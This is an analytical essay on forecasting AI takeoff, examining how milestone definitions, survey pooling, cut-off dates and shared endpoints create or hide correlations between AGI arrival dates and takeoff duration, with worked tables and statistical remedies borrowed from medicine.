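If AC needs ten times as much effective compute as expected, the later milestones should too. The group doesn't say this explicitly, but it follows from how the model's inputs fit together. The user sets how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives, and taste improves from there as effective compute grows. SAR requires a fixed level of taste, so how many times more effective compute it needs than AC depends on the starting taste and how fast taste improves, not on how much AC needs. TED-AI and ASI lie further up the same scale, so their requirements should shift with AC's as well.

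As a simplified example, suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year before AC and 2 OOMs a year afterwards, with AC at 3 OOMs above today's level and ASI at 7 OOMs above it.

| Change | AC | ASI | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| AC needs 1 OOM more, and ASI moves with it | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| AC needs 1 OOM more, and ASI stays at 7 OOMs | Year 4 | Year 5.5 | 1.5 years |
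| The label "AC" moves up by 1 OOM, and nothing else changes | Year 3.5 | Year 5 | 1.5 years |

The second row is closest to the AI Futures Model. Disagreement about the time horizon required for AC shifts the dates of all the milestones but leaves the length of takeoff roughly unchanged, so by itself it creates little correlation between date and duration.

The real model won't match that row exactly, because the world will have changed by the time a later AC arrives. Lifland told AXRP that growth in computing power and research staff will slow a lot within a few years if AI hasn't automated much by then. A takeoff that begins in the late 2030s would then be slower than one that begins in 2028, because new chips would speed it up less.

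In the April update, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved earlier by about a year and a half to two years for AC and by about a year and a half for TED-AI, which is consistent with the milestones moving together. The update is only weak evidence of this, because the trend in time horizons had changed as well as Kokotajlo's threshold, and a faster trend would move both milestones earlier anyway.

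The last row of the table covers changes to the group's headline milestone. AI 2027 used the superhuman coder, which has to be as productive as a company's human coders would be if each were as good as the best of them, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. An AC only has to replace the company's existing coders, so it comes earlier on any path, and a takeoff measured from it is longer. The group's November 2026 update moved to SAR, which makes the measured takeoff shorter. A SAR must by definition also qualify as an AC, so when Lifland put SAR in 2027, he must have moved his AC forecast at least two years earlier than his August median of January 2030.

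The distinction between AC and SAR depends on treating taste as a separate skill. METR's simpler model doesn't include taste as a separate skill, and Kwa reads its forecast as applying to either milestone.

### What sets the distance from AC to ASI

AI's level of taste when AC arrives can change takeoff speed without changing the date of AC. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, AI had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by the time it made coding ten times as fast, which sounded about right to him. Reaching SAR from there requires taste to improve by 3.1 standard deviations. If AI's taste were one standard deviation better when AC arrived, the remaining distance would be about a third shorter, so takeoff would be faster and ASI would come sooner. Among people who disagree only about this input, those who forecast faster takeoff will therefore also forecast earlier ASI,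 though they all give the same date for AC.

New evidence about taste can still affect the date of AC. Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. He takes this as a reason to expect AC sooner, because if human-level taste is closer than expected, human-level coding probably is too. He could instead have concluded that AI will have better taste when AC arrives, which would speed up takeoff without changing the date of AC.

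Takeoff speed depends most on how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. In April, Kokotajlo's median for this slope was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Using Lifland's value with Kokotajlo's other settings lengthens the AC-to-ASI takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years. The slope affects where the milestones fall, since a value of 3.0 puts SAR 30% closer to AC on the effective compute scale than 2.1 does. But its value is a claim about AI rather than a choice of definition, and it also determines how much AI progress speeds up further progress.

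Lifland explained the feedback to AXRP with two quantities. When AI software becomes ten times as efficient, the improvement in AI's taste adds M OOMs to research effort. Each further tenfold gain in efficiency takes β OOMs more accumulated research than the last, because the easy ideas have gone. If M is larger than β, progress accelerates even without new chips or better coding. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before it is

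b = 2^(β/M − 1)

Lifland's median settings in December gave 0.315 for β and 0.248 for M, so b was about 1.2 and each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Replacing only Lifland's slope estimate with Kokotajlo's would raise M to about 0.354 and lower b to about 0.93, so each doubling would take 7% less time than the last.

Kokotajlo expects AC earlier than Lifland and a faster takeoff, but the two differences mostly come from different inputs. Kokotajlo's AC date is June 2028 and Lifland's is December 2029. The AC requirement accounts for 14 months of that 18-month gap, and the present doubling time accounts for the other 4. They disagree about takeoff mainly because they use different slopes. If Lifland adopted Kokotajlo's one-year requirement, their AC dates would be only a few months apart, but they would still disagree about takeoff. If they shared the same path and differed only in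 the AC threshold, Kokotajlo's lower threshold would give him a longer takeoff than Lifland.

In August, after seeing P-Zero's research, Lifland raised his slope to 2.3, which speeds up takeoff. The group also began to include the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which slows takeoff and makes the fastest cases less likely.

### The link between early arrival and fast takeoff

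AI 2027 came with separate forecasts for timelines and takeoff. To forecast takeoff, the forecasters estimated how long a company's human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided by the speed-up from AI. Lifland roughly recalled on AXRP that they estimated three years for humans to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and that AI made them five times as fast, which cut the step to three-fifths of a year. When the two forecasts are separate, an early arrival in a simulation doesn't affect the length of takeoff unless someone manually links them.

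The AI Futures Model uses the same settings before and after AC, so it can produce a connection between timelines and takeoff speed by itself. The group found that b is below about 0.7, the older model's typical value, in 17% of all simulations and 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Simulations with feedback that strong are therefore about twice as likely as average to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Still, nearly two-thirds of the 2027 simulations have weaker feedback than AI 2027 assumed.

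Unlike a correlation between dates and durations, this result doesn't depend on subtracting one milestone's date from another's, because b is a ratio between doubling times. Moving the ASI milestone up or down would not change b, and the difference between 17% and 35% can't be a result of shared endpoints. However, b is not a duration, and it leaves out new chips and further progress in coding, both of which shorten takeoff in the full simulations.

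The link comes partly from settings that matter both before and after a superhuman coder arrives, presumably including how much a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back research. The rest comes from the group's assumption that coding and taste improve at correlated speeds. That assumption may well be right, since Halstead reasons the same way about P-Zero's results, but we can't tell from the 35% how strong the link would be without it.

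The model's equations give some support to Kokotajlo's suggestion that accumulated computing power could make late takeoffs extremely fast. Suppose two simulations reach AC with the same effective compute, but the later one has ten times as many chips and algorithms only a tenth as efficient. With β at 0.315, the later one's software improves about twice as fast for the same research effort (10^0.315 ≈ 2.1), because more of the easy ideas are left. It can also run more experiments. But the slower growth in chips that Lifland expects in the 2030s would tend to slow late takeoffs. The comparison between 17% and 35% doesn't show which effect is larger among late arrivals, because it singles out only the earliest ones. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he wanted to think about the question more, and that for takeoff, how to build the model mattered more than evidence about its settings.

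The new model predicts a later superhuman coder and a slower takeoff than its predecessor, which resembles the link between timelines and takeoff speed, but the two changes have largely separate causes. With Lifland's median settings, the date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in one version of the AI 2027 model to December 2031 in the new one. The group attributes about two years of this five-year delay to a smaller effect from AI research automation before the milestone. It attributes about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and various new estimates. The longer median takeoff comes mainly from a new way of estimating how fast taste improves.

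### Adjusting the forecasts by hand

None of the authors publishes the model's output unchanged as a forecast. In January, Lifland's forecast was about a year and a half later than the model's output for AC and about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| | Model | Lifland's forecast |
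|---|---|---|
| Median date of AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Median date of TED-AI | Mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Time between the medians | About 5.5 years | About 2.5 years |

Lifland forecasts a later date for AC than the model does because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. He forecasts an earlier date for TED-AI because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up a takeoff. Each adjustment has reasonable grounds, but together they give him a faster takeoff than the model, with later arrival if measured by AC and earlier arrival if measured by TED-AI.

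Moving every simulation's AC date by the same amount, and every TED-AI date by another fixed amount, would not change the correlations across simulations, so the adjustments don't show whether Lifland thinks the link is stronger or weaker than it is in the model. The gap between his medians is also a poor guide to the length of takeoff. He told AXRP that his median dates were about three years apart, while his median for the time from AC to TED-AI was only about 1.25 years, because both distributions have long tails.

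Halstead's adjustments in August change the correlation because they affect some simulations more than others. To allow for the automation of chip research and production, he gives each simulation a maximum time from AC to TED-AI, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. This leaves a one-year takeoff unchanged but shortens a ten-year takeoff to 6.75 years on average and a twenty-year one to 9.25. If late arrivals tend to have long takeoffs, the limit brings their takeoff lengths closer to those of early arrivals, and choosing the limit at random weakens the correlation further. He also gives a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, in case research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

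Halstead then reweights the simulations because he finds the model too confident about AC. He lowers the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Simulations in which AC arrives after January 2035 now count for about twice as much, and each keeps its own takeoff. If those simulations have slow takeoffs, his overall takeoff forecast becomes slower, even though he adjusted only the probabilities for AC.

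Kokotajlo also checks his dates against AI 2027 by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027. At 75% of its pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo used this comparison to bring his median for AC forward by one month. He doesn't stretch the rest of the scenario in the same way. If he did, its one-year takeoff would last 16 months at 75% and 20 months at 60%. The time to AC and the length of takeoff would then increase in proportion, because both would depend on the same estimate of pace.

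## Surveys and forecasts that mix definitions or stop at a cut-off date

Lifland and Kokotajlo share a definition of AC, but respondents to a large survey may interpret "AGI" or "all human tasks" differently. Pooling their answers can hide or reverse a real correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration.

### Two definitions in one panel

Suppose four people forecast AI on the straight path, where effective compute grows at a constant rate. All four expect superintelligence at 8 OOMs above today's level. Two use a mild definition of AGI, which AI meets at 2 OOMs, and two use a strict one, which it meets at 6. In each pair, one person expects effective compute to grow by 1.25 OOMs a year and the other expects 0.8.

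| AGI threshold | Growth a year | AGI (A) | Superintelligence (B) | Takeoff (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1.25 OOMs | Year 1.6 | Year 6.4 | 4.8 years |
| 2 OOMs | 0.8 OOMs | Year 2.5 | Year 10 | 7.5 years |
| 6 OOMs | 1.25 OOMs | Year 4.8 | Year 6.4 | 1.6 years |
| 6 OOMs | 0.8 OOMs | Year 7.5 | Year 10 | 2.5 years |

Within each pair, only the growth rate differs, so the correlation between A and D is +1, but across all four people it is −0.69. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

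The law of total covariance shows where the reversal comes from. It splits the covariance of a mixed group into two parts:

Cov(A, D) = average covariance within each definition + covariance between the definitions' averages

In the mild pair, the AGI dates are 0.45 years either side of their average and the takeoff durations are 1.35 years either side of theirs, which gives a covariance of 0.45 × 1.35 ≈ 0.61. The strict pair has these distances swapped, so its covariance is the same and the first part, the average of the two, is 0.61. The mild pair averages 2.05 years to AGI and 6.15 years of takeoff, while the strict pair averages 6.15 and 2.05. In each pair, one average is 2.05 years below the overall mean of 4.1 and the other is 2.05 years above it, so the second part is −(2.05²) ≈ −4.20. Adding the two parts before rounding gives a total of about −3.60.

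A much smaller disagreement would also reverse the sign. With these growth rates and two AGI thresholds centred on 4 OOMs, the pooled correlation turns negative once the thresholds are more than about 1.7 OOMs apart. If the four people give the date of superintelligence instead, the second part disappears because both pairs have the same average date, and the correlation is +0.39. It is still well below +1 because the two definitions of AGI add variation to the durations that is unrelated to the date of superintelligence.

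The sign of a pooled correlation therefore depends on whether people disagree more about the pace of progress or about how much further AI has to go to reach AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives some reason to think that the remaining distance matters a lot. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two groups made the same predictions, but it would be surprising if they had expected very different rates of progress. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree largely about how much further AI has to go.

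The law of total covariance works for any way of dividing people into groups, so a large second part is a definitional artifact only if the groups mean different things by "AGI". They may instead share a definition and disagree about distance. Even people who are given the same definition may not use it. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 in response to a Metaculus question. The AI Futures Project notes that he interpreted parity at the time as something like TED-AI, although AI might satisfy the question's actual wording sooner.

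### The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but their 50% date for machines doing the same for every *occupation* was 2116.

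The two milestones, machines that can do every task and full automation of occupations, are worded so that they describe almost the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. A takeoff from the first milestone to the second should therefore last no time at all, and it would be a mistake to treat them as the start and end of a 69-year takeoff.

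The two dates also come from different people. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants answered the question about tasks (1,714 responses) and others the question about occupations (774), so no respondent gave a gap between them. The gap also varied between surveys, from 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. If it measured the expected length of takeoff, the last change would mean that researchers cut their forecast by a third in little more than a year.

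Nobody knows why answers to the task and occupation questions differ. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Grace and colleagues also suggest in their 2024 preprint that some people might have counted physical work only when they thought about occupations, or might have predicted when employers would adopt the machines despite instructions not to.

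The 2047 date is the year in which the average of the participants' forecast curves reaches 50%. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers before averaging the curves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the date a median estimate, but it is not the median researcher's answer. For occupations, the average describes hardly anyone's forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one with probabilities near zero and the other near 100%.

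Tom Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two ways of asking one question, and combines the answers into a single 50% date of 2073. His practical reason is that when the two dates are reported separately, papers mostly cite the earlier one. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations. But combining the answers makes a difference between the questions look like uncertainty about AI. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

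The format of the questions could also create a correlation. The survey gave half the participants certain probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half certain years and asked for the probabilities. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the groups should have had much the same views. Suppose the survey had also asked for the date of superintelligence, and the answers had doubled too, from 25 years to 50. Takeoff would then have lasted 8 years in the first group and 16 in the second, and pooling the answers would have produced a correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff because of the format alone.

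The survey did ask about takeoff directly. It asked 282 people to assume that machines could do every task and estimate the chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow. Their median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, the same as in 2022, even though the forecast date for all tasks had moved 13 years earlier. This fits the view that the speed of takeoff doesn't depend on when it begins, but it is weak evidence, since comparing two surveys doesn't show whether the people with the earliest dates expected the fastest takeoffs. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so anyone could check this among the people who answered both questions.

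### Several milestones in one 2026 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 wave, which included questions about two milestones that could mark the start and end of a takeoff.

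| Milestone | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. A footnote to the same post instead describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a more demanding milestone than the one the panel had in mind.

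The medians are about twenty years apart for both groups, but the forecast start already looks too late. In May, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success for Anthropic's Mythos model. Wiblin reports that the time horizon at 50% success doubles every four months. If the horizon at 80% success grows at the same rate, it will reach eight hours about five and a half months later, in the autumn of 2026.

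The two medians don't show how much the experts would change their AGI forecast if the start milestone arrived four years early. They could move it four years earlier, more than four years earlier, or not at all, depending on how closely progress on software is tied to progress on everything else.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), a smaller survey from February, reports a much earlier median of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Its 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential risk. Definitions probably explain little of the 17-year difference from the expert panel. The panel's AGI has to cover every non-physical occupation, which is stricter, but it doesn't have to do physical work and is allowed to cost more than people do. The choice of respondents probably matters more, since people who think AGI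 is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

The 59 respondents did not all mean the same thing by AGI, though. Several said that including physical jobs made their dates later, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. If the survey had also asked for the time from AGI to superintelligence, the respondents who included physical jobs would probably have given shorter takeoffs, as the strict pair does in the example above.

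### Takeoff questions on forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A separate question on AGI has a harder Turing test and requires the system to assemble a model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

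Two more questions are about how many months will pass between weak AGI and a later milestone. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), the later milestone is AI that can match the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, including physical tasks. In Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), it is a superintelligent "oracle", which only has to answer questions. The table gives the latest available figures for each.

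| Question | Median | As of | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of weak AGI | April 2028 | Spring 2026 | About 1,700 |
| Date of AGI | 2033 | February 2026 | Nearly 2,000 |
| Weak AGI to superintelligence | 32.6 months | October 2025 | 332 |
| Weak AGI to superintelligent oracle | 22.4 months | October 2025 | 240 |

The figure for AGI comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which criticises the definition. The five-year gap between weak AGI and AGI is hard to interpret as a measure of general progress, because a forecaster who is pessimistic only about robots will also predict a long gap.

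Only 332 people forecast the time to superintelligence, so at most a fifth of those who gave a date for weak AGI answered both questions. The median takeoff forecast fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 in July 2025, then rose to 32.6 that October. We can't tell from these medians how much of the movement came from people changing their minds and how much from new people joining.

In the comments on the survey of safety leaders, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris for his own median estimate of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. He declined to give one because the answer might depend on "finicky details" of the definitions, and said his views were close to those of the AI Futures Model.

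On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, people can bet on whether six months or fewer will pass between its users declaring AGI and declaring superintelligence. Monthly polls decide both dates, and neither poll defines its term. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed. The market therefore measures how quickly users' opinions about the two terms change. If users grow stricter about "superintelligence" as AI improves, takeoff will look slow however fast AI improves.

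### What separate medians leave out

Suppose a forecaster publishes two estimates: AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2034, and takeoff is equally likely to last two years or six. The forecaster might believe that a two-year takeoff would follow AGI in 2030 and a six-year takeoff would follow AGI in 2034, in which case the correlation is +1. The opposite pairing gives −1, and if all four combinations are equally likely, the correlation is zero. The published estimates are the same in all three cases, so readers can't infer the correlation from them. Even if the forecaster published a full distribution for each quantity separately, readers still couldn't tell which dates go with which durations.

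The Metaculus medians show how much can depend on the missing information. In October 2025 the median for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding 32.6 months puts superintelligence in June 2030, about three years before the median for AGI. That order is impossible, because AI that matches the best humans at everything would also pass the AGI tests.

Medians can't generally be added, just as they couldn't be subtracted in Davidson's simulations. The sum is correct if the earliest weak AGI always brings the fastest takeoff, the next earliest the next fastest, and so on. If the date and duration are independent, the median for superintelligence is later, because a long delay in either one is enough to make it late. Both forecasts have long tails, and a rough calculation from their quartiles (assuming independence and lognormal distributions) puts the median in about 2033. The same two forecasts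 thus give dates three years apart, depending on a correlation that neither includes. Independence would remove the contradiction, but that doesn't show that Metaculus users think date and duration are independent. Different people answer each question, so there may be no single user whose forecasts contradict each other.

A survey can show how two forecasts correlate across people only if it asks the same people for both and keeps each person's answers together. The survey of safety leaders did this for AGI dates and estimates of existential risk. It found a correlation of −0.25, so people with earlier dates tended to see more risk, though with 59 respondents this falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had used one questionnaire to ask both when human-level AI would arrive and how soon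 superintelligence would follow. Their headline findings were a median date of about 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, and a wait of less than 30 years from then to superintelligence. Those two figures alone can't show whether the people who gave earlier dates also expected shorter waits.

When a survey keeps each respondent's answers together, a correlation between them can reflect the respondents' temperament rather than anything about AI. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) examined whether people who were cautious about the date of human-level AI were also cautious about how many occupations were at risk. A cautious temperament could likewise lead someone to give both a late date for AGI and a long takeoff. That correlation would remain even if everyone used the same milestones.

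A correlation between people's medians also differs from a correlation across one person's possible futures. Everyone on a panel could think that early AGI makes a fast takeoff more likely, and their medians could still show no correlation. Shlegeris made a similar point when a commenter compared the spread of the 59 answers with the range in Kokotajlo's own forecast for ASI, which ran from 2027 to 2195.

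A conditional forecast shows one person's beliefs more directly. In a Metaculus question from 2022, forecasters estimate how much existential risk AGI will pose if it arrives in each of several periods. In October 2025 the estimates were 40% for arrival in 2025–2029 and 29% for the 2030s. A takeoff question could use the same format, with forecasters estimating the number of months from AGI to superintelligence if AGI arrives in 2027, 2030 or 2040.

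### Cut-off dates

Many forecasts include a condition such as "given AGI by 2100". To see how such a condition can affect a forecast, suppose takeoff is equally likely to start in year 2, 4, 6 or 8, and equally likely to last one year or five, whenever it starts.

| Start | End if takeoff lasts 1 year | End if takeoff lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 7 |
| Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
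| Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 11 |
| Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 13 |

Across all eight cases, the correlation between start date and duration is zero. If only the cases in which takeoff has finished by year 10 are counted, the two long takeoffs that start late drop out and the correlation becomes −0.44. Takeoffs that start in year 2 or 4 still last three years on average, but those that start in year 6 or 8 all last one year. The late takeoffs are all fast because slower ones would not have finished in time to be counted. A cut-off at year 12 removes only one case and gives a correlation of −0.24. With a cut-off at year 13 or later, the correlation is zero again.

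A cut-off applied to the start milestone doesn't create a correlation. If we keep every takeoff that starts by year 5, whenever it ends, both durations remain equally common for each start date and the correlation stays at zero. Conditioning on AGI by 2100 is therefore fairly safe when AGI begins the takeoff, as it does for Bostrom, though narrowing the range of dates can weaken a real correlation. When AGI ends the takeoff, as it does in effect for Davidson, the same condition excludes long takeoffs that start late.

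The expert panel's AGI question has this condition. If takeoff were measured from eight-hour software tasks to AGI, AGI would be the end milestone, so the cut-off would in principle affect the correlation. The effect would probably be small, because a takeoff that starts around 2030 has seventy years to finish before the cut-off.

The cut-off has a larger effect on the date. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast is a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date of 2050. This calculation is only an approximation because it treats the medians as one person's forecast. The 2057 date is the one to compare with forecasts that don't assume AGI will arrive before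 2100.

Some markets combine the cut-off date and takeoff speed in one question. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* gave a 20% chance of a fast takeoff before 2030, where "fast" means that superintelligence and major disruption both come within six months of AGI. If traders thought AGI had a 25% chance of arriving by then, the 20% would mean they expected an early takeoff to be fast, but if they thought AGI was almost certain by then, it would mean they expected a slow one.

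Answer forms have cut-offs too. The Metaculus question on superintelligence records any takeoff longer than 600 months as "more than 600", and in July 2025 Metaculus users put 12.1% of the probability there. The median is unaffected, but calculating a mean or an ordinary correlation requires an assumption about how long those takeoffs last.

Answers of "never" cause the same difficulty. AI Impacts replaced them with 100 million years in the 2023 survey, which did not affect its averaged curves but greatly changes an average of the years themselves. Among respondents who gave a year for an even chance of automating all occupations, Adamczewski reports a median of 70 years after the survey and a mean of about 784,000. A few such extreme answers would determine the sign of an ordinary correlation, but leaving them out would remove the people who expect the longest waits. Ranking the answers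 from earliest to latest avoids both problems, because "never" is placed last whatever number replaces it.

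## Tests that separate real coupling from definitional artifacts

A survey's correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration is hard to interpret because the arrival date is also one end of the takeoff. This would be true even if the survey gave everyone the same definitions, kept each person's answers together and had no cut-off date. Doctors and statisticians ran into this problem long before AI forecasters did, and several of their remedies also apply here.

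### Survival times, bones and blood pressure

Suppose a man dies of cancer at 70. He survived for 3 years after diagnosis if his doctor found the cancer when he was 67, but for 10 years if a screening programme found it when he was 60. Screening makes his survival time seven years longer even though he dies at the same age. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias. The arithmetic is the same as for Brockman and Hassabis, with diagnosis in place of AGI and death in place of superintelligence.

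The usual remedy in a screening trial is to count from the day participants joined instead of from diagnosis. Researchers offer screening to a random half and compare how many in each half die of the disease. The counterpart for AI is to compare what two people expect AI to be able to do in a given year, whatever they call it.

In 1897 Karl Pearson found a similar problem with ratios. If we divide two unrelated quantities by a third, the two ratios correlate because they share a denominator. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the example of measuring three bones of the skeleton and grouping the measurements in threes at random. The ratios of two of the bones to the third will still have a positive correlation, probably close to 0.5. Pearson called this "spurious correlation", and because of it the baseline correlation for such ratios is about 0.5 instead of zero.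 Expressing takeoff as a fraction of the time until AGI creates the same problem. The time until AGI is the denominator, so the fraction tends to be small when AGI is late, even if the date of AGI and the duration of takeoff are unrelated.

A fall in blood pressure is calculated from the starting reading, so the two can be correlated even if a drug works equally well on every patient. In many trials of drugs for high blood pressure, the patients with the highest starting readings showed the largest falls, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked best on them. Chiolero and colleagues report that this pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis. In 1962, P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the change with the average of the two readings instead. That correlation is zero whenever the readings before and after treatment have the same spread, so any other value means that the patients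 have become more alike or less alike.

In a 1981 paper in the *Annals of Surgery*, Joseph Archie used the term "mathematic coupling" for cases where one variable contains all or part of another. In the most common of his four types, researchers calculate one variable from the other. Calculating the length of takeoff by subtracting one milestone date from another creates this type of coupling. Archie warned that applying statistical techniques correctly makes the problem worse, because they hide the overlap and lend support to the mistaken result.

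Yu-Kang Tu and Mark Gilthorpe reviewed the remedies in 2007 and defended Oldham's method against the popular view that Blomqvist's correction, which adjusts for measurement error, is better. Chiolero and colleagues later simulated the weights, relative to height, of 500 children between the ages of 5 and 10. They found that Blomqvist's correction recovered the true correlation and Oldham's method usually did not. The two findings are compatible because Oldham's method estimates how change relates to the value halfway through, while Chiolero and colleagues tested it on how change relates to the value at the start.

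A correlation between two quantities that share an endpoint can still be real. Stroke researchers have argued for years over a rule that most patients recover about 70% of the movement they could regain, which critics attribute partly to coupling. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) responds with simulated patients. In one set, patients' first and later scores are unrelated, but the later scores have only 16% of the variance of the first. The first score then has a correlation of −0.93 with the change. Because everyone ends up at a similar level, the patients who start worst really do improve most. A doctor could therefore use the first score to predict how much a patient will improve, but not where the patient will end up.

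If superintelligence can't arrive until data centres are built, a later AGI really does leave a shorter takeoff, however carefully everyone has defined the two milestones. A test therefore has to account both for people using different definitions and for takeoff duration being measured from the AGI date.

### Fix the thresholds and try every pair

To remove differences in definition, we can mark several thresholds on a single scale and record when each simulated path crosses them. For each pair of thresholds, we then correlate the time between crossings with the date of the first crossing and with the date of the second. If stretches of progress are independent, the time between crossings will have a correlation near zero with the first date and a positive correlation with the second. If one cause speeds up the whole path, both correlations will be positive for every pair.

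METR's simpler model has few enough inputs to try this by hand. Thomas Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, and his range for 1/k runs from 1.5 (a steep automation curve) to 4.2 (a shallow one). At the model's starting rates, software becomes 5 times as efficient each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that growth stayed constant, the time needed to go from a share p of research automated to a larger share q would be

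years = (1/k) × [ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))] ÷ ln 13

where ln is the natural logarithm. The extremes of Kwa's two ranges give four cases:

| Automated in January 2026 | 1/k | Years to 90% | Years from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |

Adding a threshold at 75% makes three pairs:

| Thresholds | Correlation of duration with start date | Correlation of duration with end date |
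|---|---|---|
| 75% and 90% | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| 75% and 99% | +0.79 | +0.97 |
| 90% and 99% | +0.91 | +0.97 |

Earlier arrival goes with faster progress for every pair, and the start dates show the same pattern, so neither the choice of thresholds nor the shared endpoint explains the sign. The exact values mean less because they come from four extreme cases and leave out the speed-up from automation and the slower growth of computing power after 2029. Kwa also intends the model for timelines, not for the takeoff to superintelligence. The link follows from assuming that one value of k applies all the way up the curve. If the last few tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the earlier ones, the correlations will be weaker. The test can show a link inside a model, but the model's assumptions need separate evidence.

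The method also needs a scale on which a threshold represents the same level of capability in every future. The AI Futures Project notes that effective compute depends on some other measure of capability, because we can say that software has become ten times as efficient only if we know what it is efficient at achieving. The group now finds the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Two systems with the same effective compute could differ a lot in coding and judgement, even though they would fall on the same side of any threshold on the scale.

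Surveys have an additional weakness, which is that people are careless with dates. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* sets out the algebra for patients. An error in the first measurement also enters the change, with the opposite sign. In the same way, a respondent who puts AGI a year too late, while giving the intended date for superintelligence, makes the calculated takeoff a year too short. Blomqvist's correction deals with this if we know e, the share of the variance in stated AGI dates that is just error:

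corrected slope = (observed slope + e) ÷ (1 − e)

If the observed takeoff gets 0.1 years shorter for each year that AGI is later, and a tenth of the variance in AGI dates is error, the corrected slope is zero. A survey could estimate this error share, e, by asking people the same question twice, a few weeks apart. It could also ask for the takeoff duration directly, which keeps errors in the AGI date out of the duration. But if the researchers then add the duration to the AGI date to get a date for superintelligence, errors in the duration will enter that date.

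### Change the definitions and the causes separately

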